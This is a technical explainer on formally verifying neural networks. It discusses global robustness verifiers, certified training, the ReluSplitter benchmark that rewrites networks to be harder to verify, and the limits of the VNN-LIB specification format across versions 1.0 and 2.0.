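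The running times suggest that the number of proofs is limited by the method as well as the problem. SABRE solves linear programs with a general-purpose solver. On ACAS Xu, a solved instance took 116 subproblems and about 86 seconds on average, or 0.7 seconds per subproblem. On the convolutional digit classifier, each subproblem took about 15 seconds. α,β-CROWN got through 154 million subproblems in 49 seconds for the six-input drone. The drone network was much smaller and the property was different, but the gap in speed is so large that a faster way to bound differences between two runs could plausibly prove many more of these properties.

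A longer time limit would probably help less. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) lists global robustness among the problems that produce too many branches for branch and bound. The number of branches needed can grow exponentially, but the number the method can process grows only in proportion to the time limit. The paper's measurements are for local robustness. On one digit classifier with 500 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN proved 33% of the images robust with a limit of 10 seconds and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Attacks succeeded on so few images that 90% could still be robust.

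### More changed inputs, more unstable neurons

Fukuda and colleagues also varied how many inputs could change between the two runs. They used 45 instances and two copies of a network with 2,068 ReLUs in total:

| Share of inputs that can change | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Solved by splitting single neurons | Solved by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17 | 40 | 41 |
| 25% | 36 | 28 | 40 |
| 50% | 83 | 20 | 35 |
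| 100% | 406 | 17 | 24 |

Letting all of the inputs change, rather than half, made almost five times as many ReLUs unstable. Splitting on differences remained more effective than splitting single neurons, but SABRE still solved only 24 of the 45 instances in which all inputs could change.

CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which splitting single neurons did better overall, though the result depended on ε. With ε = 1/256, single-neuron splitting added 16 proofs and SABRE added 5. With ε = 2/256, the better of the two single-neuron rules added 11 and SABRE added 10. With ε = 3/256, single-neuron splitting added 4 and SABRE added 8.

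A possible reason, based on the single-ReLU example, is that splitting on the sign of Δ removes a gap of at most ε/2, which is little when ε is small. Splitting a neuron in one copy settles whether its ReLU is on, and that can matter at any ε. The researchers give a similar explanation, but the other image networks show no such reversal. They add that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable neurons, so each split on a difference improves the limit only slightly. With one CIFAR-10 network and so few proofs, this explanation remains a guess. The researchers propose combining both kinds of split but leave open when a verifier should switch between them.

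SABRE's rule for choosing splits mattered too. When it picked the differences at random, it added 44 proofs on ACAS Xu instead of 67, still far more than the 12 from splitting single neurons. On the traffic signs, it added 9 instead of 33, well below the 24 from splitting single neurons.

In the image benchmarks, the "global" domain Ω was only a small box around one image. Each pixel value could differ from the original by at most 2/256 to 12/256, depending on the box, so even the largest box spans less than a tenth of each pixel's range. Within the box, the verifier compared pairs of images that differed by 1/256 to 3/256 per pixel. These proofs cover more than local robustness at a single image, because both inputs can vary, but they don't cover the network's behaviour on a new photograph. Only the ACAS Xu instances took their domain from the operating limits of a system.

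### Limits from the weights alone

A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. A network with Lipschitz constant L is (ε, Lε)-globally robust for every ε over the whole domain, so an engineer who knows L doesn't need a verifier to search for counterexamples.

The simplest way to find such an L uses only the weights. If every input of a linear layer changes by at most ε, an output changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A ReLU doesn't increase a change, so multiplying together each layer's largest sum gives a valid L. In ITNE's example network, the sums are 1.5 and 2, so L = 3, and a change of 0.1 in each input moves the output by at most 0.3. This bound is slightly looser than ITNE's 0.275 and much tighter than the 1.44 from relaxing the copies separately.

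The product can also be far too high, because it assumes that every layer amplifies changes as much as it can, and in the same direction. The function max(0, x − y) − max(0, x − y) is always zero, but each of its two layers has a largest sum of 2, so L = 4. The overestimate can grow with depth, because the product includes a factor for each layer.

Researchers can instead build the limit into the network's design. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that gives a classifier an extra class for "no answer". The network returns this class whenever the highest score leads the next one by less than a threshold calculated from the Lipschitz constants. If the lead is more than 2Lε, every input within ε gets either the same answer or "no answer".

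This makes a proof require almost no computation, but the network must reject many inputs when L is high. The designer therefore has to keep the weights small during training, which restricts the functions that the network can learn. A network that rejected every input would satisfy the property, so the useful measure is the share of inputs that it answers correctly.

### Confident answers only

The extra class solves a problem that every global property about classes has. A classifier that uses at least two classes has a boundary between them, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. A property that required every close pair to get the same class would therefore be false for every useful classifier, so even a better verifier could not prove it.

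In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) ask how confident a classifier must be to guarantee that a given change to its input won't alter its answer. They define confidence as the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest gap above which the answer never changes. It handles small changes to every pixel as well as brightness changes, shifts, rotations and dark patches.

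VHAGaR encodes both runs as one mixed-integer program, whereas SABRE relaxes the ReLUs of two copies of the network and splits them. A standard solver then tightens upper and lower bounds on the answer. VHAGaR adds known relations between the two runs, such as neurons whose values must rise or fall together. It also searches for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence but whose class the change can alter, since each one rules out all lower confidence thresholds.

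With a time limit of three hours per problem, VHAGaR's upper and lower limits on the threshold differed by 1.9 on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. VHAGaR was also 130.6 times faster. In one test, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen asked how confidently a network must classify an image as a 2 to guarantee that blackening a 3-by-3 square in the centre won't change the classification to a 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold. Methods that sampled images gave a value about a third as high because they missed inputs that the network classified confidently but misclassified once the square was blackened.

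Each threshold applies to only one class or one pair of classes. It accounts for every possible image, including noise that no camera would produce. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that the property could in theory be restricted to meaningful images, but this requires a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist. The threshold may therefore be higher than real images require. If few real images reach the threshold, the proof is still correct but has little practical use.

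Athavale and colleagues measure confidence with the softmax function, which turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Their property requires that if the network classifies an input with confidence above κ, it must assign the same class to every input within ε of it. They encode two copies of the network in Marabou, which can't process softmax, so they approximate softmax with a piecewise-linear function.

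The replacement works well for two classes but poorly for many. Apart from the error of the straight pieces, the approximated probability can be wrong by up to

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²

for n classes. This is 0 for two classes, 0.33 for the five pieces of advice in ACAS Xu, and 0.5 for ten digits. To prove robustness above a confidence of 0.9 for ten classes, the verifier would have to prove it for the approximated network above 0.4. That removes most of the benefit of restricting the property to confident answers.

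The experiments used four networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on tables of personal data. For a network that rates credit risks, Marabou found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. For the other three, it proved robustness at every threshold above 0.5 in less than a minute.

Those quick proofs may show little more than that the networks rarely change their answers. With two classes, the confidence can't be below 0.5, so a threshold just above 0.5 excludes almost nothing. One of the three networks predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 and is right 77% of the time. About 76% of the people in that dataset earn less, so a network that always answered no would do nearly as well.

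The same encoding can express fairness if the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity. On a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Marabou took 26 seconds to find a pair of people with different ethnicities and different predictions, even at a confidence of 0.99. Proving that no such pair exists above 0.999 took almost three hours.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) weakens the property further by counting a pair as a violation only if the network is confident about both inputs and gives them different classes. Suppose a classifier's two scores are x and 0, so its answer changes at x = 0. Its confidence exceeds 75% when x is above 1.1 or below −1.1. Two confident inputs with different classes are therefore at least 2.2 apart, so the weaker property holds for ε = 1.5. The 2024 property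 fails at the same ε because an input just above 1.1 lies within 1.5 of −0.39, which gets the other class with low confidence.

The weaker property is enough if someone rejects every low-confidence answer or passes it to a person. Otherwise, an attacker could still change a confident answer into a low-confidence wrong one. A network that is never confident satisfies both versions but is useless.

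Their verifier, TwoSafe, follows the difference between the two runs through the network, as ITNE does, and takes particular care over the inputs. An obvious way to describe a close pair is to choose x and add a change of up to ε, but then x′ can leave the domain and produce false counterexamples. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q,
x′ = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q′,

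with p, q and q′ between −1 and 1. Both values always stay between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1, and every such pair has this form. The two runs share p, so the verifier knows that they start close together.

The researchers report that this lets such a tool handle networks with up to 500 ReLUs, up from 15, and up to 561 inputs. The networks include one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises a wearer's movements. They are still small compared with the networks for which verifiers routinely prove local robustness, which can have thousands of neurons.

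## The same property on networks rewritten or trained differently

The number of ReLUs is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because verifiers that split neurons branch only on the unstable ones. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) therefore expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

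Researchers can test how much a proof depends on the network by changing only the network while keeping the written property and the input box fixed. Some rewrite the network without changing its outputs, and others train a new one by a different method. If a proof then appears or disappears, the specification format can't be the reason.

### Replacing one neuron with three

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, rewrite networks to make them harder to verify. They wanted test problems with known answers, because many competition benchmarks had become too easy and the harder ones often defeated every tool. Their program, ReluSplitter, relies on the identity

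t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t),

which holds for every number t. It rewrites a layer in four steps:

1. It uses the property's input box to compute bounds on the value z that enters each ReLU in the layer. By default, it then selects neurons that are always on.
2. For each selected neuron, it picks a number τ between the two bounds on z and replaces the neuron with a = max(0, z − τ) and b = max(0, τ − z). Both are unstable, because z − τ changes sign within the box.
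3. It adds a new layer, in which a third neuron computes max(0, a − b + τ). By the identity, a − b + τ equals z, so this neuron returns exactly what the original one did.
4. It adds neurons to the new layer that pass on the outputs of the unselected neurons unchanged.

In Li and Nguyen's example, a neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The ReLU receives a value between 3 and 7, so it is stable and a verifier can treat it as linear. With τ = 4.5, the replacement is

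a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3.5),
b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂ + 3.5),
m = max(0, a − b + 4.5).

At the input (1, 1), a is 0, b is 1.5 and m is 3, the same value the original neuron returns. But the value entering a now ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, and the value entering b ranges from −2.5 to 1.5.

Interval arithmetic still finds that m lies between 3 and 7. But the rewriting loosens the verifier's bounds on m in terms of the inputs, which matters when another part of the network depends on the same inputs. Suppose the output is y = m − x₁ − x₂, which always equals 1. In the original network, the inputs cancel and bound propagation returns exactly 1. In the rewritten one, the verifier relaxes a and b separately. Where x₁ + x₂ = 3.5, both neurons return 0, but each neuron's triangle relaxation allows values up to 0.9375. Even with the best slopes, the verifier can therefore only bound y between 0.0625 and 1.9375.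 It now needs a split to prove that y stays below 1.5, which took one pass on the original network.

The error depends on τ, which ReluSplitter picks at random, and would be largest, at 1, if τ were in the middle of the range. Relaxing a and b jointly instead of one at a time would eliminate the error, because a − b = z − τ is a linear equation that holds for every input, so it also holds throughout the tightest convex region around the pair.

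Rewriting a network can also increase the number of splits. The example network has two other unstable neurons, so the rewriting raises the number of combinations from 4 to 16. Half of the 16 don't need checking, because a and b switch at the same place in opposite directions, but a verifier can skip them only if it detects this.

In a convolutional layer, a filter applies the same weights and constant at many positions in an image, so ReluSplitter has to use one τ for all of them. It looks for the value that makes the most positions unstable.

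### What the rewriting does to running times

Li and Nguyen started with instances that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes. For each instance, they built a rewritten version and a control with the same number of neurons and layers. The control splits a neuron into two copies that switch together, with positive weights that add up to 1, so a neuron that was always on becomes two that are always on. They gave the verifiers three times the original time limit on both versions.

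The table gives each running time as a multiple of the original network's, so 1 means no change. (Li and Nguyen report these ratios minus 1.) The digit networks are fully connected, and the last two benchmarks use convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Rewritten, median | Rewritten, mean | Rewritten, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 156 instances | α,β-CROWN | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
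| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| | nnenum | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| | Marabou | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 57 |
| Digits, 41 instances | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 1.1 | 12.6 | 150 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 66 |
| | nnenum | 1.6 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 55 |
| | Marabou | 0.8 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| Oval21, 86 instances | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 26 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.8 | 46 |
| SRI ResNet, 67 instances | α,β-CROWN | 4.1 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 186 |
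| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 79 |

The medians are much lower than the means because many instances were so easy that start-up time made up most of their runtime. Harder instances slowed down more, and the time limit capped the highest ratios, so the true ratios may be larger.

On the digit networks, every verifier had solved all 41 original instances. On the rewritten versions, NeuralSAT still solved all 41, but nnenum timed out on 1, α,β-CROWN on 3 and Marabou on 13, despite the longer limit. On the two convolutional benchmarks, α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT timed out on 55 rewritten instances. Li and Nguyen reran these with a 20-minute limit, which was enough for only 7. They describe this as ten times the limit, which is true of the two minutes allowed for the original instances, but the limit for the rewritten ones was already six.

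ACAS Xu was affected least, and α,β-CROWN didn't slow down on it at all. This is probably because ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input box until most of the added neurons are stable again. α,β-CROWN's runs on ACAS Xu are also mostly start-up time, which would hide a small slowdown.

The control shows that extra size explains little of the slowdown, except for α,β-CROWN on SRI ResNet. There, α,β-CROWN took four times as long on average on the controls, and timed out on some even though it easily solved the rewritten versions. In convolutional networks the control isn't quite neutral, because replacing whole filters also duplicates neurons that were already unstable. That can't explain why the rewritten version was sometimes easier, and Li and Nguyen leave the question open. They also found that nnenum occasionally crashed on rewritten networks, so bugs may account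 for a few of the lost proofs.

ReluSplitter's networks have been a competition benchmark since 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues also gave the rewritten instances three times the limit. The 2026 version has 120 instances on 104 networks, derived from ACAS Xu, the digit networks, Oval21 and another set of CIFAR-10 networks. It includes both original and rewritten networks, so a tool's score doesn't measure how many proofs the rewriting prevented.

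### Training networks for verification

Ordinary training lowers a network's error on example inputs, while certified training lowers an upper limit on the error over a box of inputs around each example. It computes that limit with the same kind of bounds that verifiers use.

A small example shows what this does to the weights. For x between −1 and 1, the network

3·max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x + 1) − 1

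returns x. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and gives limits of −5 and 5. Training that lowers these limits would push the weights 3 and −2 towards 1 and 0, which leave the function unchanged and give the exact limits, −1 and 1. Here the tighter bounds cost nothing. But many useful functions need terms that partly cancel, and even |x| has no network with exact interval limits on every box. In such cases the easiest way for training to lower the limits is to flatten the function, and a flatter function is often less accurate.

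Training usually works best with interval arithmetic, even though it gives the loosest bounds. Baader and colleagues, citing Jovanović and others (2022), attribute this to how the bounds respond to small changes in the weights. With tighter relaxations, a bound can jump or react too strongly, which makes it hard to improve by gradient descent. DeepPoly, for instance, can switch a neuron's lower line from 0 to v when its interval shifts slightly. However, interval training constrains the network so heavily that ordinary accuracy falls.

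The team behind the verifier CORA proposed a benchmark that varies only the training method and the dataset. All its networks have seven layers of 250 ReLUs. The team trained this architecture on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, using standard, interval-based and set-based training for each dataset. Set-based training passes zonotopes through the network, which are sets with slanted sides that preserve some of the dependence between neurons. Ladner and colleagues list 60 properties and 180 instances for the nine networks, which suggests that each property applies to all three networks for its dataset. The time limit averages 30 seconds per instance, to encourage fast verification. The competition adds up each tool's points over all nine networks, so its scores rank the tools but don't compare the training methods.

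Konstantin Kaulen's 60,000 robustness queries for α,β-CROWN provide more detailed figures. They cover 10,000 test images on each of six networks, which he trained with MTL-IBP, a method that combines an interval-based loss with a loss on attacked images.

| Dataset and largest pixel change | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
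| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 20.4% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 21.8% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 9.5% | 4.0% |

("Refuted" is the remainder of the correctly classified images, on the assumption that α,β-CROWN settled all the misclassified ones, since a misclassified image is its own counterexample.)

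Networks trained without regard to robustness commonly classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training for changes of 2/255 gave 83.5% here, and training for 8/255 gave 57.2%. But on the normal network, α,β-CROWN left fewer of the correctly classified images undecided at 8/255 (2.3%) than at 2/255 (7.9%). A box for 8/255 is four times as wide in each input, which would normally make the bounds much looser. Training for a wide box can evidently more than offset the effect of its width on the verifier.

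Certified training also affects how to interpret results from earlier sections. For instance, the CIFAR-100 networks in the competition were trained with CROWN bounds, so α,β-CROWN's results on that benchmark don't show how well it could do on image classifiers not trained for verification.

### Almost exact intervals for any continuous function

The loss of accuracy might suggest that no network with tight interval bounds can compute a complicated function. A theorem that Maximilian Baader and others proved in 2020 rules this out. Take any continuous function f on a bounded domain that includes its boundary, and any error ε > 0. Then there is a finite ReLU network for which interval arithmetic computes limits L and U on every box in the domain such that

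|L − min f| ≤ ε and |U − max f| ≤ ε,

where the minimum and maximum are those of f on that box. One network works for all boxes. Since a single point counts as a box, the network's output is also within ε of f everywhere.

This is compatible with the result that no network computing the maximum of two numbers has exact bounds on every box, because the error here can be as small as we like but not zero. If a property of f holds with a margin of 0.1, a network with ε = 0.05 satisfies it too, and interval arithmetic proves it in one pass without splitting the input box. Baader and colleagues note that the same holds for tighter relaxations.

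A crude construction shows why such networks exist and why they can be enormous. It divides the range of f into closely spaced levels and lays a fine grid over the domain. For each level, it finds every box with corners on the grid where f stays above that level. Each of these boxes gets a group of neurons that returns 1 inside the box and 0 outside, apart from a thin edge. The groups' outputs are added up for each level, and the sum is capped at 1. The network adds the capped sums across all levels, multiplies the total by the spacing between levels, and adds the minimum of f. On any input box, interval arithmetic then counts nearly the right number of levels. But with five inputs and 100 grid steps per input, each level has about 3 × 10¹⁸ boxes to consider.

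Building this network also requires knowing where f stays above each level, which is the kind of question a verifier is supposed to answer. For an image classifier, nobody has a formula for the ideal f, only examples of it. Training starts from random weights and a fixed number of neurons, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will get close to a network with tight bounds.

In 2022 Wang and others found a more efficient construction and extended the theorem to other activation functions, such as the sigmoid. They also gave the first results on how hard it is to construct such networks. The theorem shows that interval arithmetic doesn't force certified training to lose the accuracy it loses today, but it offers no practical way to recover that accuracy. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations might produce more accurate networks if researchers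 can solve the optimisation problems.

### Tighter bounds or a different function?

A retrained network computes a different function, which complicates any comparison between training methods. Suppose a standard network has a counterexample near some image and an interval-trained network has none. The same written property is then false for the first network and true for the second, so the new proof is not evidence of how tight the bounds are. Retraining can also increase the margin of a property that was already true, and then even loose bounds may be enough to prove it. The same objection applies to CT-BaB, whose training changes both the controller and its Lyapunov function.

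In Kaulen's figures for the normal CIFAR-10 network for 8/255, 21.7% of all images are correctly classified but have no robustness proof. Nearly all of their robustness properties are false and only 6% are undecided, so better bounds could raise the proved share by at most 1.3 percentage points. On the wide network for 2/255, 57% of the correctly classified images without a proof are undecided, so better bounds could matter far more there.

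ReluSplitter avoids the objection because the rewritten network computes the same function. The property keeps its truth value and margin, and the control accounts for most of the effect of network size. If a verifier can no longer prove the property, the cause is therefore how its bounds and splitting rules handle the new network or, occasionally, a bug. Mao and colleagues showed that rewriting can also help verification, because adding the right neurons makes a joint relaxation exact on a given input set.

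However, ReluSplitter's networks are artificial. Training is unlikely to produce many pairs of neurons with exactly opposite weights, and a verifier could look for such pairs and merge them before it starts. The experiment shows that the way a network represents a function can prevent a proof, but not how often this happens in networks produced by training.

Comparing the two networks for 2/255 comes closer to answering that, since they share a dataset, a training method and an input box. α,β-CROWN also refuted almost the same share of images on both. The wide network has the lower proved share, 60.3% against 66.0%, but only because more than twice as many of its images are undecided. If all the undecided properties are true, the wide network is robust on 74.6% of the images and the normal one on 72.6%. The networks still compute different functions, and the undecided images on the wide one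 may have smaller margins. But ranking the two by proved robustness favors the normal network, which may be both less accurate and less robust.

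## Properties the format could not state: power grids, linear models and monotonicity

A property can also go unproved because nobody could write the query for it. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB describes a single network with one array of inputs and one array of outputs. Its assertions can use addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison, but they can't include a sine or refer to a second network. Queries in the competition also keep conditions on the inputs separate from conditions on the outputs.

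Researchers usually get around these limits by appending layers to the network that compute the part of the property the format cannot express. The query then only has to compare the new output with a fixed number. Three benchmarks in the 2025 competition contain properties of this kind, so the results show whether verifiers could prove them once they could be stated.

### Power flows

Electricity grid operators must decide how much power each generator should produce so that supply meets demand and no line overloads. This optimisation problem is called AC optimal power flow, and some researchers train neural networks to predict its solution. ml4acopf, a benchmark from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, tests whether the predictions satisfy the physical constraints.

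One constraint limits the power on each line. If the line has no losses, that power is

p = b·V₁·V₂·sin(θ₁ − θ₂),

where b is a constant of the line, V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its ends, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their phase angles. Suppose a network predicts the voltages and angles. The claim that p stays below a limit concerns only the network's outputs, but version 1.0 has no way to write the sine. The proposers therefore attached a second part to the network, which takes the predictions and computes how far they violate each constraint. The query asks for a demand at which the violation exceeds a tolerance.

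The verifier must now bound sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids as well as ReLUs. α,β-CROWN supports all of these. Kaulen and colleagues report that it decided 63 of the 69 instances, proving 58 and refuting 5. PyRAT decided 39 and NNV 17.

These properties are local because each query allows only small changes around a demand that has a valid solution. The proposers also adjusted the size of the changes and the tolerance until a simple gradient search no longer found violations easily. The proofs therefore don't show that the predictions are accurate enough for a real grid.

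LSNC-ReLU, a neural controller benchmark, avoids trigonometric functions in another way. The α,β-CROWN team replaced the physics of a drone with a small ReLU network that approximates it. The queries therefore contain only linear layers and ReLUs, but a proof holds only for the approximation, not for the drone. α,β-CROWN decided all 80 instances. No other tool has results on this benchmark, so trigonometric functions can't be the only obstacle for other tools on such problems.

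### A threshold that depends on the input

LinearizeNN concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates the images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that vary the surroundings. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University approximated the controller with a set of linear models, each for one region of states. They wanted to prove that the network's output y stays close to the model in each region:

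A·x + b + L ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + U.

The limits on y depend on the input x, but a competition query compares outputs with fixed numbers. The proposers therefore added a connection that copies the inputs to the end of the network, and a linear layer that subtracts the linear model from y. The new output is z = y − A·x − b, and a counterexample is an input for which z is below L or above U.

Combining the network and the linear model into one network can even help the verifier. Suppose the network computes y = 2x for x between 0 and 1, and the linear model is also 2x. A verifier that computed the two ranges separately would get 0 to 2 for both, so it could only bound the difference between −2 and 2. Bound propagation through the combined network subtracts one expression from the other and gets exactly 0.

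α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA and nnenum all decided every one of the 60 instances, with 59 proofs and 1 refutation. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, which suits input splitting.

The proposers attribute the workaround to VNN-LIB, but it is hard to say whether the format ruled out the direct version. Version 1.0 never had a formal syntax, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers implemented incompatible variants of it. A file that compared outputs with inputs might have worked in one tool and failed in another.

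### Monotonicity

Databases estimate how many rows a search will return before they run it. A search for customers aged 30 to 50 can't return fewer rows than a search for customers aged 30 to 40, so a network that makes these estimates should never give the wider search a lower number. This property is called monotonicity. A counterexample consists of two inputs, but a query in version 1.0 of the format describes only one.

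The usual solution is to merge two copies of the network into one file. The merged network takes both inputs and returns both outputs or their difference. The NN4Sys benchmark includes monotonicity properties for networks that estimate the size of search results and for networks that choose the quality of a video stream. It also includes limits on prediction errors.

Merging is unnecessary if one of the two inputs is fixed. If x₀ is fixed, f(x₀) is a known number, and the verifier can check whether any larger input gives an output below that number. Collins Aerospace included monotonicity around sample points, among other properties, in a benchmark on networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Six tools decided all 62 instances. But a proof of monotonicity around a point covers only comparisons with that point, just as a local robustness proof covers only one reference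 image.

α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in NN4Sys. This result is weaker than it looks, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark with researchers at Northeastern University, and they adapted the networks and specifications for the competition. The published scores also don't separate monotonicity from the limits on prediction errors.

The table shows how many instances each tool decided. It leaves out SobolBox, which reports proofs without proving anything. A dash means the tool has no results.

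| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ml4acopf | 69 | 63 | – | 39 | – | – | 17 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 41 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 | 120 | 40 | – | 22 | 17 |

α,β-CROWN decided 317 of the 323 instances, or 98%. On CIFAR-100, whose robustness properties version 1.0 can state directly, it decided 129 of 200. For the best tool, then, the main obstacle in these three benchmarks was stating the property. For PyRAT, which decided 43% of the instances, stating it was often not enough.

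The 98% covers only properties that someone managed to rewrite and considered suitable for a competition, so it excludes the properties that people gave up on.

### The argument that languages hold verification back

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that researchers have concentrated on fast algorithms and neglected the languages in which people state properties. Among other evidence, they note that version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format has no formal definition, so nobody can prove that a tool interprets it correctly. Stating robustness around one image takes a single line of mathematics, but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB when the network has 792 inputs. A query also can't refer to a dataset, although robustness claims often concern every image in one.

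They also describe an "embedding gap" between the quantities people care about and the numbers a network receives. Suppose an input encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. A query could require that x = 0 or x = 1, but each such choice doubles the number of cases, so 20 choices give about a million. Users therefore tend to write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also admits meaningless values such as 0.97. The resulting claim is stronger than the one they intended, so it can be false even when the intended one is true.

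Most verifiers ignore rounding, so a proof may also apply to a different program from the one that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who showed how to find floating-point counterexamples to properties that a verifier had proved over the real numbers. Others have built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. Even a verifier that models rounding needs the order in which the program adds numbers, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, doesn't specify that order.

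Cordeiro and colleagues compare eight existing tools on five features: a precise semantics, support for the embedding gap, agreement with the deployed program, proofs that another program can check, and a link between the property and training. No tool has all five, and α,β-CROWN, which they include as one of the best-performing verifiers, has none.

Yet α,β-CROWN decided nearly every instance in the table above, so the missing features evidently don't stop a verifier from finding a proof once it has a query. They affect which queries people write and whether the proof covers the program people use. The paper supports its case with examples and doesn't estimate how many properties are lost. Some of the researchers also have a stake in the answer, since Daggitt develops the specification language Vehicle and Girard-Satabin develops another, CAISAR. Competition results can't refute the argument,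 though, because benchmarks include only properties that people could write down.

In languages such as Vehicle, users write a property in a form close to mathematics, and a compiler turns it into VNN-LIB queries. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey describe how this works in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*. Their main difficulty is that VNN-LIB has variables only for a network's inputs and outputs. Suppose the property concerns two positive quantities a₁ and a₂, and the network receives x₁ = a₁ + a₂ and x₂ = a₁ − a₂. The compiler has to solve for a₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and a₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2, and then require both expressions to be positive.

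The compiler turns all ten ACAS Xu properties, written in real-world units, into 42 queries in about half a second. In tests on robustness and monotonicity with up to 6,000 inputs, its running time grew linearly with the number of inputs. Translation is therefore unlikely to slow a proof down much.

### What version 2.0 adds

Matthew Daggitt asked for comments on version 2.0 of VNN-LIB in July 2025 and announced its release that December, both on the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*. The new version can state monotonicity without a merged file:

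```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))

(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))
(assert (>  Y[0,0] V[0,0]))
```

(The example leaves out the version line and the limits of the input box.) The line `equal-to` declares that g is the same network as f, applied to a separate input. The assertions describe two inputs, X and U, that have the same second value. U's first value is at least as large as X's, but its output is smaller. If no such pair exists, f never decreases when only its first input rises.

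A related declaration, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks that have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also name several inputs and outputs of one network, or refer to values in its hidden layers. The condition in LinearizeNN no longer needs extra layers, because an assertion can compare an output directly with an expression in the inputs.

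Users also declare a number type for every input and output, such as 32-bit floating point or 8-bit integer. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the standard doesn't convert between types. This causes a problem for one of the uses that Roy and colleagues give for `isomorphic-to`, which is checking that a network still behaves the same after quantisation. Quantisation replaces a network's numbers with less precise ones. If one output is a floating-point number and the other an integer, no assertion can compare them. Users can declare everything as `real` instead, but then the solver may ignore rounding, which is the main thing quantisation changes.

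ONNX has no formal semantics of its own and keeps changing, so Roy and colleagues list what any network format must supply, including its number types, the function that each network computes, and the rules for arithmetic and comparison. They call this list a network theory and define the meaning of a query relative to it. They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical definitions and proofs for consistency. People can therefore prove that a compiler or solver respects the standard, although someone still has to supply the theory for ONNX. A working group has been preparing a formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024 but hasn't announced a release date.

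A solver can follow the standard without supporting all of it. For instance, it can report through the standard's command-line interface that it accepts only queries about a single network.

### What version 2.0 still can't state

The grammar for assertions allows "and", "or", six kinds of comparison, addition, subtraction and multiplication. It has no sine, so ml4acopf would still need a network to calculate the power flows. But that network can now stay in a separate file, with equations that link its inputs to the predictions. This keeps the prediction network the same as the one people deploy.

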